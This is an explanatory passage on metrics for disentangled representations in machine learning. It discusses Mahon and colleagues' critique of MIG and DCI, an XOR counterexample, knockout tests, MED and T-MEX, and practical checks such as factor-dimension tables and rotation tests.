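Mahon and colleagues identify two faults that several measures share. The first arises when a measure chooses the best dimension for each factor separately, so that one dimension can represent two factors. In their example, the pictures show blue and yellow squares and circles, and the representation has two dimensions, one of which is noise. The other is 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles and random for the other two kinds, so it predicts colour and shape with 75% accuracy each.

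If the second dimension now learns to predict shape with 70% accuracy, the code gets closer to having one dimension per factor. But MIG and DCI both fall, because no single dimension clearly represents shape any more. Mahon and colleagues propose matching all factors at once, each to a different dimension, as MCC does. When they instead chose a dimension for each factor separately in a β-TCVAE trained on Shapes3D, size and a colour factor were assigned to the same dimension.

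The second fault concerns information that is spread over several dimensions. Their example is the exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they agree. One can turn it into a code that gets full marks on everything discussed so far. Let the factors be two independent random bits, and let the code be

$$c_1 = z_1, \qquad c_2 = z_2, \qquad c_3 = z_1 \text{ XOR } z_2.$$

The third dimension changes whenever either factor changes, but on its own it carries no information about either factor, and fixing one factor leaves the dimension's variance unchanged. The BetaVAE, FactorVAE, R² and MIG scores are all 1, as is MCC if it ignores unmatched dimensions. DCI is also 1 if its regressions use the two clean copies.

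Mahon and colleagues propose two tests. Single-neuron classification measures how well one can predict a factor from its matched dimension alone, with a correction for guessing. Neuron knockout removes that dimension, trains a small neural network on the remaining ones and measures how much accuracy drops. In the XOR code, the network can still compute $z_1$ from $c_2$ and $c_3$, so accuracy does not drop, and the test detects the third dimension.

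For β-VAE on Shapes3D, a network that used all dimensions predicted the factors with 99.8% accuracy. Using only the dimension matched to each factor gave 19.9%, and removing that dimension from the full code lowered accuracy by only 8 points. On 2D Shapes, the corresponding figures were 24.8% and 40 points. These are poor results for a model meant to disentangle factors, but they don't all show that dimensions mix factors. If two dimensions encode the same factor and nothing else, removing one doesn't lower accuracy, even though the code is modular. Mahon and colleagues want each factor in a single dimension, so they consider this duplication a fault too.

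They also checked which measures predict success on a practical task. They withheld every picture with a certain combination of shape and size, then tested whether a classifier could recognise the combination from the code. Across models and datasets, the classifier's accuracy correlated at 0.85 with single-neuron classification, 0.72 with knockout, 0.57 with MIG and 0.46 with DCI. They did not include the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores in this comparison.

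*An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* proposes MED for large codes. MED is DCI with mutual information in place of regression importances, after each mutual information value is divided by the factor's total over all dimensions. MED took under 20 seconds on a thousand-dimensional code that took over 14 hours with DCI. The 40-degree code has a MED of about 0.04. The XOR code has a MED of 1, because MED also compares one dimension with one factor at a time.

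Yao and colleagues avoid this limitation with a measure called T-MEX. For each dimension and factor, they test whether the dimension still depends on the factor once all other factors are known. T-MEX counts the results that differ from the expected pattern, so lower is better. The third dimension of the XOR code would fail because, once $z_2$ is known, it depends entirely on $z_1$. In their simulation, the model that isolated one variable averaged 0.12 errors, and a copy with two other variables deliberately mixed in had 2. The weakness of T-MEX is that each test gives only a yes or a no, so with enough data a trace of a second factor counts as much as an equal mix.

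### Checks a reader can ask for

Since every one of these numbers can mislead, the most useful thing a paper can print is the full table of factors against dimensions. Eastwood and Williams draw theirs as a grid of squares, with larger squares for greater importance. Anyone who computes the FactorVAE score already has the numbers for such a table. For each fixed factor, one averages each dimension's variance after division over many batches and subtracts the result from 1. For a linear code with independent factors this gives the weight shares:

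| Code | Dimension | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 40° | $c_1$ | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1 |
| Rotation by 40° | $c_2$ | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1 |
| XOR code | $c_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR code | $c_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR code | $c_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a modular code, each row has a single entry of 1 unless its dimension is unused. If the factors are independent and the table includes all of them, a row that sums to less than 1 belongs to a dimension that responds to combinations of factors. The last row would look like an unused dimension in a table of correlations or mutual information, but here the two can be told apart, because the dimension varies and no single factor accounts for the variation.

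A second check is to copy the code, scale two dimensions that carry different factors to equal variance, rotate them by 40 degrees and recompute every measure. If the original pair was clean, the rotated pair is mixed, but its R² is unchanged. Its BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores will typically stay the same too, so they are not evidence that the original pair was clean. DCI should drop sharply. If DCI rises instead, the original pair was probably mixed, and the rotation has undone some of the mixing.

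The third is the baseline recommended earlier, an untrained network with the same architecture and number of dimensions. The comparison should include DCI, which also tends to rise with code size, and MCC, computed on the same number of samples for both networks.
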